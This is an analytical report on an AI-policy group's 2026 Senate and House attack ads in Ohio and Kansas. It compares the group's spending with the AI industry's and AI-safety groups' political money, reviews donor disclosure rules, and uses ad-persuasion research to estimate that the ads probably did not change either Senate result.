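There is no confirmed total for outside spending against Marshall in Kansas, so the group's share of it can only be estimated, but it was probably larger than in Ohio. If the group split its money evenly, it spent $1.25 million in each state, and its share in Kansas would be as low as in Ohio only if outside groups had spent $112.3 million against Marshall too. That is hard to believe, because Kansas has a quarter of Ohio's population and forecasters still considered Marshall's seat safe in July.

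If the group divided its money by population, its shares of outside spending in the two states would be closer. Its $500,000 in Kansas would be the same share as in Ohio if outside groups had spent about $28 million against Marshall, and a larger share if they had spent less. If they spent $20 million, Tomorrow Together would account for 2.5% of the total under the population split and about 6% under the even one. It would be a minor participant either way, but 6% is enough for a regular television viewer to notice.

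### The industry's ads in the same states

Build American AI, the group behind the ads praising data centers, spent more than Tomorrow Together in the two states combined. It ordered at least $2.5 million of advertising in Ohio and $1.1 million in Kansas between September 7 and October 24, according to the analysis Truthdig published. It also ordered $1.5 million in Wisconsin, where Tomorrow Together was attacking Representative Derrick Van Orden. Jesse Hunt, Build American AI's head of communications, confirmed it was spending over $5 million across the three states but would not comment on the exact amounts.

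Tomorrow Together could have matched the industry group Build American AI in Ohio only by spending nearly all of its $2.5 million there. In Kansas, it would have spent slightly more than Build American AI if it split the money evenly between the two states, but less than half as much if it divided the money by population.

The two campaigns also differed in pace. Build American AI spent roughly $56,000 a day on its Ohio ads over about six weeks. Tomorrow Together announced its ads with eleven days left. If it spent $2 million in Ohio evenly over those days, that was about $180,000 a day, more than three times as much. Most of Build American AI's known ad orders had ended by then, so voters may have heard the case for data centers in September and early October, before the ads against the senators ran.

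These sums did not buy opposite things, however, since the industry group's ads took no side in the Senate races.

### Andreessen's and Horowitz's gifts to Husted

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, are among the largest donors to the AI industry's political groups. Each has given at least $3,500 to Husted's campaign since late 2025, according to Truthdig, which cited FEC filings. Federal law lets a person give a candidate up to $3,500 per election this cycle, and the primary and general count as separate elections.

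Husted took money from two of the AI industry's main political funders, but the $7,000 was less than 0.05% of what his campaign raised, so it doesn't show that he depended on them. Campaign finance law also let Andreessen give $25 million to a super PAC, about 7,000 times his minimum known gift to Husted.

Andreessen also had business interests in Ohio. He sits on the board of Meta, which is building a large data center called Prometheus in New Albany, near Columbus. His firm has invested in OpenAI, a partner in the Pike County project. He could therefore gain from friendlier attitudes toward data centers in Ohio whichever candidate won, and Build American AI's ads were meant to encourage those attitudes.

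### Leading the Future

Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025. Leading the Future had received about $125.79 million for the midterm cycle as of October 29, according to Truthdig. The firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, its two founders gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Together, these five donors gave more than 99% of the total.

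Leading the Future raised about 19 times the $6.5 million that Tomorrow Together spent on the midterms. It passes some of its money to two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, which each received $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, Axios reported. A viewer who saw American Mission's name at the end of an ad would have had to look up its filings to find Leading the Future, then look up Leading the Future to find the Brockmans.

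### Public First

Two former members of Congress launched Public First, the main opposing network, in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Its central organization, the nonprofit Public First Action, has ties to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC supports both.

Public First Action's organizers said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that in February. In July, it announced another $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million (CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*). By the organizers' figure, other donors had given about $60 million before Anthropic's second gift.

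Anthropic said the July donation could not be used to influence any candidate's election. The condition stops Public First Action from passing that money to its super PACs, but its practical effect is limited. If the nonprofit can pay for its lobbying and issue ads with Anthropic's money, it can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. It had already sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter.

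People who work in the industry also gave to the network directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios. The OpenAI employees who gave were helping to fund the opposite side of the dispute from their company's president.

Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million Senate budget was larger than the combined balance of the three Public First super PACs, which had about $2.1 million left at the end of June. Those super PACs could still raise more, though, and the nonprofit behind them had much more money. Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the end of June. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC that Democratic organizers founded with support from tech workers, had nearly $400,000.

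Unlike Tomorrow Together, Public First also helps Republicans. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes a Public First Action project supporting Republicans who had backed AI safeguards, including Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Tom Cotton of Arkansas. The project began with more than $7 million in advertising, nearly three times what Tomorrow Together planned to spend against Husted and Marshall.

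### Why a small group could stand out

The two big networks spent most of their election money in primaries, $50.7 million in all, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for the news site The Intercept. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores of New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office republished. That suggests the Public First side spent roughly $13 million supporting him, more than his opponents in the AI dispute spent, but he still lost.

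The networks then largely stayed out of the races that would decide control of Congress. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by October 29. The networks would have needed $130 million in direct spending for that 5% to equal Tomorrow Together's $6.5 million, more than two and a half times what they put into the primaries. So Tomorrow Together very probably spent more on direct ads in close general-election races than the two networks combined, at least until the final days.

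The 5% covers only direct spending, not issue ads. Build American AI's issue-ad campaign alone cost over $5 million in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. With those ads included, the industry probably spent about as much as Tomorrow Together in contested states, or more.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns for limits on corporate money in politics, told The Intercept that AI companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI systems. That may be why the networks held back, but they also had an ordinary reason to prefer primaries. The primary usually decides who wins a safe seat, and an outside group can help choose the winner without taking sides between the parties. A group that wants allies in both parties risks more in a race like Ohio's. Tomorrow Together wanted Republicans to lose, so it did not have this concern.

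AI-focused PACs were still spending little by the standards of Senate campaigns. They had spent $55.5 million in all federal races by August, according to a tally by Tech Influence Watch, a project of the technology writer Molly White (cited in Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). SLF PAC alone spent more than that against Brown. Another $20 million or more in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, went to state-level races. Companies had reason to care about those races even while they asked Congress to take over regulation, because state lawmakers write the laws that preemption would override.

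### When donors become public

A super PAC must register with the FEC within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000. It then files regular reports that name everyone who has given it more than $200 in the calendar year, with their occupation and employer. A group that began raising money in September would normally file its first regular report in October, covering September.

Reports on independent expenditures are due sooner, within a day in the last weeks of a campaign. They list the amount spent, the company that received it, the candidate, and whether the ad supported or opposed that candidate. If Tomorrow Together's ads were independent expenditures, its 24-hour reports would show how it divided the $2.5 million between Ohio and Kansas. But a super PAC does not list its donors in these reports.

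Voters depend on the pre-election report to learn who a group's donors are. In 2026 it was due on October 22 and covered money received through October 14. Tomorrow Together announced its Senate ads on October 23. The next report, due on December 3, covered October 15 through November 23. Someone who gave the group $2.5 million on October 15 could have paid for every Senate ad without voters learning their name until a month after the election.

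The gap applies to all super PACs, and there is no evidence that Tomorrow Together timed its fundraising to exploit it. A group that had raised the money by October 14 would have had to name its donors before the vote. The delay matters more for new groups because voters have no earlier reports to consult. By contrast, voters could read more than a year of Leading the Future's filings by October 2026.

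### Who paid for Tomorrow Together?

Press coverage of the group focuses much more on its founders than on its money. Neither Raw Story nor the AP article that ABC News published names a donor. It remains unconfirmed who gave, how much the largest donors gave, and whether any of the money came through a nonprofit or another PAC.

The amounts suggest that the group had wealthy backers. It spent $6.5 million on the midterms within about two months of its launch, then announced a research program with $1.1 million to start, so it needed at least $7.6 million in cash or firm pledges. New groups seldom raise that much from small donors so quickly. This is an inference from the size of the budget, which does not show who the backers were.

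The donors' identities would help explain the group's purpose. If most of the money came from people who usually fund Democratic campaigns, that would suggest AI was mainly a promising issue for beating Republicans. Money from longtime funders of AI safety work would suggest a stronger interest in the policy itself. Money from an AI company or its employees might mean one part of the industry was using the ads against another. No confirmed evidence supports any of these possibilities.

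Even a complete, lawful FEC report might not show where Tomorrow Together's money originally came from if its largest donor were a nonprofit. When the nonprofit Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the super PAC properly reported Public First Action as the donor and did not have to name the nonprofit's own donors.

### Which side was more open about its money?

Leading the Future has been more open about its funders than the other large groups, though it disclosed only what the law requires. Its filings show that five donors, each with an obvious connection to the AI industry, supplied almost all of its money. This lets critics name Andreessen and Brockman in their ads.

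Build American AI is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explained when the group launched. Its filings with the Federal Communications Commission show which Ohio stations ran its ads and when, but not whose money paid for them. Leading the Future's donors are likely sources because the two groups are linked, but the link does not prove that those donors paid.

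Like the network that wants lighter AI rules, Public First, which wants stricter ones, combines super PACs that report their donors with a nonprofit that can keep them private. The nonprofit, Public First Action, raised far more than the super PACs. Anthropic chose to announce its own gifts, but the Los Angeles Times reported in June that millions more had come from donors whose identities were not public.

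How open Tomorrow Together is about its donors depends on its legal form, which is not settled. A super PAC would be more open than Build American AI, even if some donors were named only after the vote, but a nonprofit might not be. The group's House ads accused Republicans of "lining their pockets," so voters had a fair reason to ask who benefits from the group's own campaign.

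## Did the ads change either result?

The ads almost certainly didn't change either result. Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted by about 240,000 votes in Ohio, and Adam Hamilton beat Roger Marshall by about 60,000 in Kansas. Going by research on political ads, $2.5 million spent in the last eleven days of a campaign would move far fewer votes than either margin. The ads may still have won some votes, but nobody can say how many, because nobody knows how the same people would have voted without them.

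Campaigns rarely test whether their ads change the result. As The New Republic's *Do political ads even work* points out, a candidate can't run a second campaign as a control group, and no candidate willingly gives up television ads to see what happens.

Democrats flipped eight Senate seats in states that Donald Trump had carried in 2024, and Tomorrow Together is known to have bought Senate ads in only two of those states. Republicans could therefore lose such seats without the group's ads. But the states and candidates differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether the ads made Husted's and Marshall's defeats any larger.

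### What else hurt Husted

David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Newsweek before the election that the biggest factor in Ohio was that "Trump's popularity has plummeted." He said Trump had "given away the Republican advantage" in the state, and that Ohio became very competitive when people voted on economics (Stevenson).

CNN's survey of Ohio voters fits that account. It found that 57% disapproved of Trump's performance and 41% approved. Brown won 85% of those who disapproved. Husted won 93% of those who approved, but there were too few of them for him to win. The survey can't show how many votes Husted lost because of Trump, since approval of a president closely follows party loyalty.

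High prices were part of the reason. Mother Jones, a left-leaning magazine, reported that voters tied the cost of gas and groceries to Trump's policies, including the war with Iran, and that this hurt Republicans more than a midterm usually hurts the president's party. *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) also attributed Brown's win to his focus on affordability.

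Husted also had problems of his own. His name came up repeatedly in court hearings about FirstEnergy, a utility that secretly funneled tens of millions of dollars into electing state lawmakers, who then passed a bailout for struggling power plants. Prosecutors did not charge Husted, but FirstEnergy had given his political operation $1 million. He also faced criticism for taking tens of thousands of dollars from the retail billionaire Les Wexner, whose finances the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had managed.

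The FirstEnergy scandal may have made Brown's attacks on data centers more effective, since both concerned electricity companies, political favors and household bills. If so, some voters who seemed to be reacting to AI were partly reacting to the scandal, which was already years old.

Mother Jones also thought Vivek Ramaswamy, the unpopular Republican candidate for governor, had probably kept some of Husted's supporters at home. Ramaswamy lost to Amy Acton, the first Democrat to win the governorship since 2006. Husted also got less of the usual benefit of incumbency because Brown was so well known that a quarter of likely voters in a September poll by Bowling Green State University thought he was the sitting senator.

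### What else hurt Marshall

In Kansas, 57% of voters also disapproved of Trump, and 88% of those who disapproved chose Hamilton, according to CNN's survey. The war's effect on diesel prices also hurt Marshall. CBS News' *Adam Hamilton wins Kansas 2026 Senate election* (2026) listed fuel prices and health care costs among the main issues and reported that Marshall tried to distance himself from Trump in the final weeks by criticizing immigration enforcement.

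Health care was an awkward subject for Marshall, a doctor. A New York Times investigation found that he had sued more than 700 of his patients over unpaid bills. Hamilton ran an ad in which a woman blamed her arrest on a missed $50 payment to Marshall. Marshall's campaign called the ad defamatory and said she was arrested for failing to appear in court over larger debts. The dispute kept the lawsuits in the news. Roehrman (2026), in *The 2026 midterm election in Wichita and Kansas is over*, wrote that the lawsuits and questions about where Marshall lived dogged the last weeks of his campaign.

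Hamilton also raised much more money than Marshall, $19.2 million to $7.5 million by mid-October. The difference was more than four times Tomorrow Together's whole Senate budget. National Republicans sent millions to help Marshall, which made up for some of the gap.

Other Kansas Democrats did well too. KMUW's *Kansas officials certify election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* (2026) reported that Democrats won the races for governor and attorney general and took 20 state House seats from Republicans. Tomorrow Together is not known to have spent anything on those races.

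The governor's race casts some doubt on AI as an explanation for Hamilton's win. Cindy Holscher, the Democrat, disagreed with her opponent about data centers far more than Hamilton did with Marshall. If the issue had driven votes across Kansas, Holscher might have been expected to do better than Hamilton, but she won by 11,100 votes and Hamilton won by more than 60,000. The evidence is weak because Hamilton was a well-known pastor facing an opponent with unusual problems, and data centers are only one part of the AI debate.

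### Did the polls move after October 23?

Polling suggests the ads had no large effect in Ohio, since Brown's average lead was the same before and after the announcement. Five polling operations surveyed the state between mid-September and October 22 and again after October 23: The New York Times with Siena University, YouGov, Rasmussen Reports, InsiderAdvantage and the Trafalgar Group. Brown led by an average of 2.2 points both in their last polls before the announcement and in their final polls.

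In Kansas, three organizations polled before and after. The New York Times and Siena found the race tied in late September and Hamilton 5 points ahead at the end. Hamilton's lead grew from 2 points to 4 in Emerson College's polls and shrank from 3 points to 1 in YouGov's. His average lead across the three grew from about 1.7 points to 3.3.

A change that small could easily be sampling error. It could also be real but unrelated to AI, because the candidates held their last debate on October 21 and the argument over Marshall's lawsuits continued. Hamilton was already competitive before the ads. *Adam Hamilton beats Roger Marshall, ending Kansas Democrats' drought* (Skinner, 2026) reports that YouGov had him ahead in early October and that two InsiderAdvantage polls that month found the candidates within a point of each other.

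Brown won by 5.2 points, about twice his lead in the final polling averages. A late shift toward him might explain the difference, but so might polls that slightly underestimated him throughout the campaign. If the ads moved the Ohio race by half a point, five polls before the announcement and five after would not reliably detect it.

### How much political ads usually do

The evidence that casts the most doubt on campaign persuasion comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017). Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments that compared voters contacted by real campaigns with similar voters who were not, and added nine experiments of their own on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate of the average effect of contact on vote choice in a general election was zero.

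Most of that evidence concerned mail, phone calls and visits. Their best guess for television and online ads was also zero, but it was based on fewer studies. Their explanation was that by the end of a general election, voters have already heard most of what they care to know about the candidates and can infer the rest from the party label, so repeating the information has little effect.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested ads more directly in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments on a total of 34,000 people. They randomly assigned some people to watch one or two campaign ads and others to watch a car insurance ad, then asked everyone how they planned to vote. Most of the 49 campaign ads attacked Trump or Hillary Clinton.

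On average, the ads changed support for the candidate they were about by 0.7 percentage points in the intended direction. That estimate was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.7 to 2.1 points. The ads had a clearer but also small effect on how much people liked a candidate, about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. *Errata*, a later list of eight corrections to the paper, left both averages unchanged.

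Tomorrow Together's ads were attacks by an outside group. In one of the paper's analyses, attack ads moved votes 2.8 points more than positive ones, while ads from outside groups moved them 2.3 points less than ads from candidates. Neither difference was statistically significant, and together they would nearly cancel out. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, which gives little support to the idea that a well-chosen message can win over many voters of one kind.

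People in these experiments saw an ad once or twice and answered questions right away. Viewers at home might see an ad ten times, which could make it more effective, but they might also leave the room or forget the ad in the days before they vote. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) avoided some of these problems by measuring election results. They randomly assigned where ads with more than 1.1 million impressions would run and compared the Democratic vote share across precincts. The effect was again small.

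John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied television ads in elections from 2000 to 2018 and found larger effects in lower-profile races than in presidential ones, though they acknowledged "significant limitations" in what is known. An ad about Husted or Marshall could therefore have done more than an ad about Trump or Clinton, whom almost everyone already had an opinion about. This is more plausible for Kansas than for Ohio, where campaigns and outside groups spent about as much as they might in a presidential battleground.

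Randomized surveys show that some ads persuade better than others and that it is hard to guess which ones will. Campaigns often pay the testing company Swayable to run these surveys on their ads, and the company worked on every Senate race that the Cook Political Report rated a toss-up before the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tomorrow Together's ads could have been unusually persuasive, but there is no published test of them.

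### Was AI an exception?

Kalla and Broockman found that late persuasion seemed to work in general elections in one circumstance, when a candidate had taken an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign had invested heavily in finding voters who might change sides over it. One organization identified such voters by running large experiments early in the election year to see who responded, then concentrating on similar people.

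Tomorrow Together could argue that AI met the first condition, since large majorities of voters in both parties wanted rules for the industry. AI was also a newer subject than taxes or abortion, so voters may still have wanted to know more about it. In Kansas, where the Senate candidates rarely discussed AI, voters could have learned something new from an ad.

But neither senator's record fit the argument well, although Marshall's call for a "light touch" came closer. The second condition also seems doubtful, because the group had existed for less than two months and has not described any early experiments to find persuadable voters in Ohio or Kansas.

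The ads told viewers less that was new in Ohio, where Brown had been attacking Husted over data centers since July. Viewers who cared about Husted's ties to the industry had probably already heard of them, and another ad in the last week of October gave little reason to respond to those who had ignored the issue for months.

### The cost of starting late

Late ads have an advantage because voters have less time to forget them. In 2006, a campaign for governor of Texas let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly choose when and how heavily about $2 million of television and radio ads would run in different parts of the state. They surveyed voters daily and found that the ads had strong effects that soon faded. Build American AI's ads praising data centers, which ended in Ohio on October 21 according to Truthdig, may therefore have had little influence left by November 3.

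Starting late also left Husted and Marshall little time to answer. They would have had to write, film and place a reply within days, while also responding to attacks on prices, health care and their personal records.

The disadvantage of advertising close to an election is that many people have already made up their minds. Kalla and Broockman found that contact months before an election often changed people's stated choices for a while, but the same methods usually failed close to the vote, even when the effect was measured immediately. Coppock and colleagues found some evidence of the same pattern. In one analysis, the effect on vote choice shrank by about 0.9 points a month, though not every version of the analysis confirmed this. If they are right, Tomorrow Together ran its ads when viewers were least willing to act on them, even if they were also most likely to remember them.

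Some people had also already voted. In Johnson County, the largest in Kansas, 167,000 people voted early in person, compared with almost 56,000 in 2022, according to KCUR's *Kansas voters turned out in historic numbers* (2026). Those votes made up about 15% of all the votes in the state, and they don't include mail ballots or early votes in other counties. Many of these people may have voted after October 23, but there were fewer people left to persuade each day the ads ran.

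### How many voters would have had to switch?

A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the number of people who would have had to switch is half the margin. For the ads to have decided Ohio, about 120,000 of Brown's voters would otherwise have to have chosen Husted. In Kansas, where the certified margin was about 60,200 votes, or 5.4 points, about 30,100 people would have had to switch.

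Dividing the ad budget by those numbers gives the most each switched vote could have cost if the ads were to decide the race. The table shows several possible splits of the budget between the states because the actual split is unconfirmed.

| | Ohio | Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of victory | 240,100 votes | 60,200 votes |
| Voters who would have had to switch | 120,000 | 30,100 |
| Share of everyone who voted for Senate | 2.6% | 2.7% |
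| Budget per switch, split by population | $17 | $17 |
| Budget per switch, even split | $10 | $42 |
| Budget per switch, all the money in that state | $21 | $83 |

To change the result in either state, the ads would have had to switch votes for no more than about $17 each, assuming the group divided the money by population. That would have been remarkably cheap. At $17 a vote, the $112.3 million that outside groups had reported spending against Husted by late October would have turned 6.6 million people against him, almost 2 million more than voted in the race. Ads become less effective as viewers see more of them, and ads for Husted would have offset some of the attacks. Both limits also applied to Tomorrow Together's ads, which ran at the end of one of the most expensive races in the country.

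Suppose every voter in both states saw the ads before voting, nobody forgot them, and they had the average effect Coppock and colleagues measured in their experiments. The ads would then have shifted 0.7% of voters, or about 32,600 people in Ohio and 7,800 in Kansas. That is roughly a quarter of the number needed to change the result in each state. With the money split by population, each switched vote would have cost a little over $60.

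Those assumptions are generous. If only half the voters saw the ads and half the effect faded, about 8,100 people would have switched in Ohio and 2,000 in Kansas, at a cost of around $250 per person. Even if everyone had seen the ads and the effect had been 2.1 points, the top of the confidence interval, neither result would have changed. The group would have needed to show almost the entire electorate ads several times as persuasive as the average one in 2016.

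In CNN's voter surveys, about 10% of Ohioans who had voted for Trump in 2024 chose Brown, which works out to roughly 230,000 people. In Kansas, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters chose Hamilton, or about 52,000. To change either result by switching these voters alone, the AI ads would have had to be the deciding reason for more than half of them in that state. Many had more obvious reasons to switch, including the price of fuel.

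An ad can also discourage the other side's supporters from voting. But each Husted supporter who stays home changes the margin by only one vote, so the ads would have had to keep 240,000 of them from voting.

But small effects "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election," Coppock said in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale University summary of the 2016 experiments. Kansas had several close elections in 2026. Pat Proctor won the race to succeed the Republican Scott Schwab as secretary of state by 5,600 votes, so 2,800 people switching sides would have changed the result. A campaign like Tomorrow Together's could plausibly have mattered there, but the margin in the Senate race was more than ten times as large.

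### The House campaign and the missing test

The group's House ads had a better chance of making a visible difference. If the group divided the $4 million evenly among the four districts, it spent $1 million in each. That would be nearly $3 per voter in a district where 350,000 people voted, compared with about 43 cents in Ohio if the Senate money was split by population. The group could also cite a specific vote for the moratorium in its House ads, which it could not do in its Senate ads.

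Wins and losses in those four districts still can't show whether the ads worked. The group chose Republicans in close races, and candidates in close races often lose when their party has a bad year. If each had a 70% chance of losing without the ads and the races were independent, all four would lose about a quarter of the time. The chance would be higher than that because a national swing against Republicans would hurt all four at once.

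A more useful test would compare each district's shift toward the Democrats with the shift in similar districts that the group did not target. The best comparisons would be districts whose Republican members voted for the same budget bill and had won by similar margins in 2024. But districts also shift for local reasons, such as a weak challenger, a scandal or a factory closing. If those reasons typically moved a district 4 points one way or the other, the average for four districts could still be off by 2 points by chance, enough to hide an effect of the usual size.

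An experiment would have required Tomorrow Together to choose at random who saw the ads. It could have withheld online ads from randomly chosen precincts, as Coppock, Green and Porter did, or shown the ads to a random half of a survey's participants. Flaherty called the House campaign partly an experiment, but the group appears not to have published a randomized test of either campaign.

Testing the ads' effect would have been expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 points, a simple survey would need about 80,000 people who had seen the ads and 80,000 who had not. A group trying to win an election also has a reason not to withhold its ads from voters it hopes to persuade. A much smaller test could have shown which ads people liked best, but not how many votes the ads won.

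### What people said after the election

The founders of Tomorrow Together have mostly made claims about public opinion since the election. "Regulating technology is where the voters are," Flaherty told the AP, adding that Democrats now had the lead on the issue. Ganapathy said of Republicans, "I'd rather be us than them." Riccardi reported that David Shor told Democrats in Denver they were watching "the birth of a new political issue" and that voters in both parties wanted regulation.

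Shor is right that voters in both parties want AI regulated, as polls before the election showed. But the AP-NORC poll had not found the Democratic lead that Flaherty described. The party's victories don't prove that one developed later, because voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats. None of these remarks is a claim that the group's ads defeated Husted or Marshall.

In the leaked memo, written before the election, the Republicans' Senate committee blamed data centers for much of Husted's trouble. His loss is consistent with that, but Brown's own ads and months of local disputes had far more opportunity to hurt him than Tomorrow Together's ads did. In his concession speech in Wichita, Marshall told supporters "I don't have any answers" and offered no explanation for his defeat.

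Leading the Future and other supporters of lighter AI rules could reasonably argue that Trump's unpopularity and fuel prices explain both defeats better than the ads do. That would be a good reason not to credit the ads, but it wouldn't justify dismissing voters' concerns about AI, because people can worry about an issue without basing their vote on it.

Tomorrow Together's research program for 2028 starts with $1.1 million. It could provide the evidence the 2026 campaign lacked if the group tests its ads on randomly chosen voters and publishes the results, even for ads that fail.
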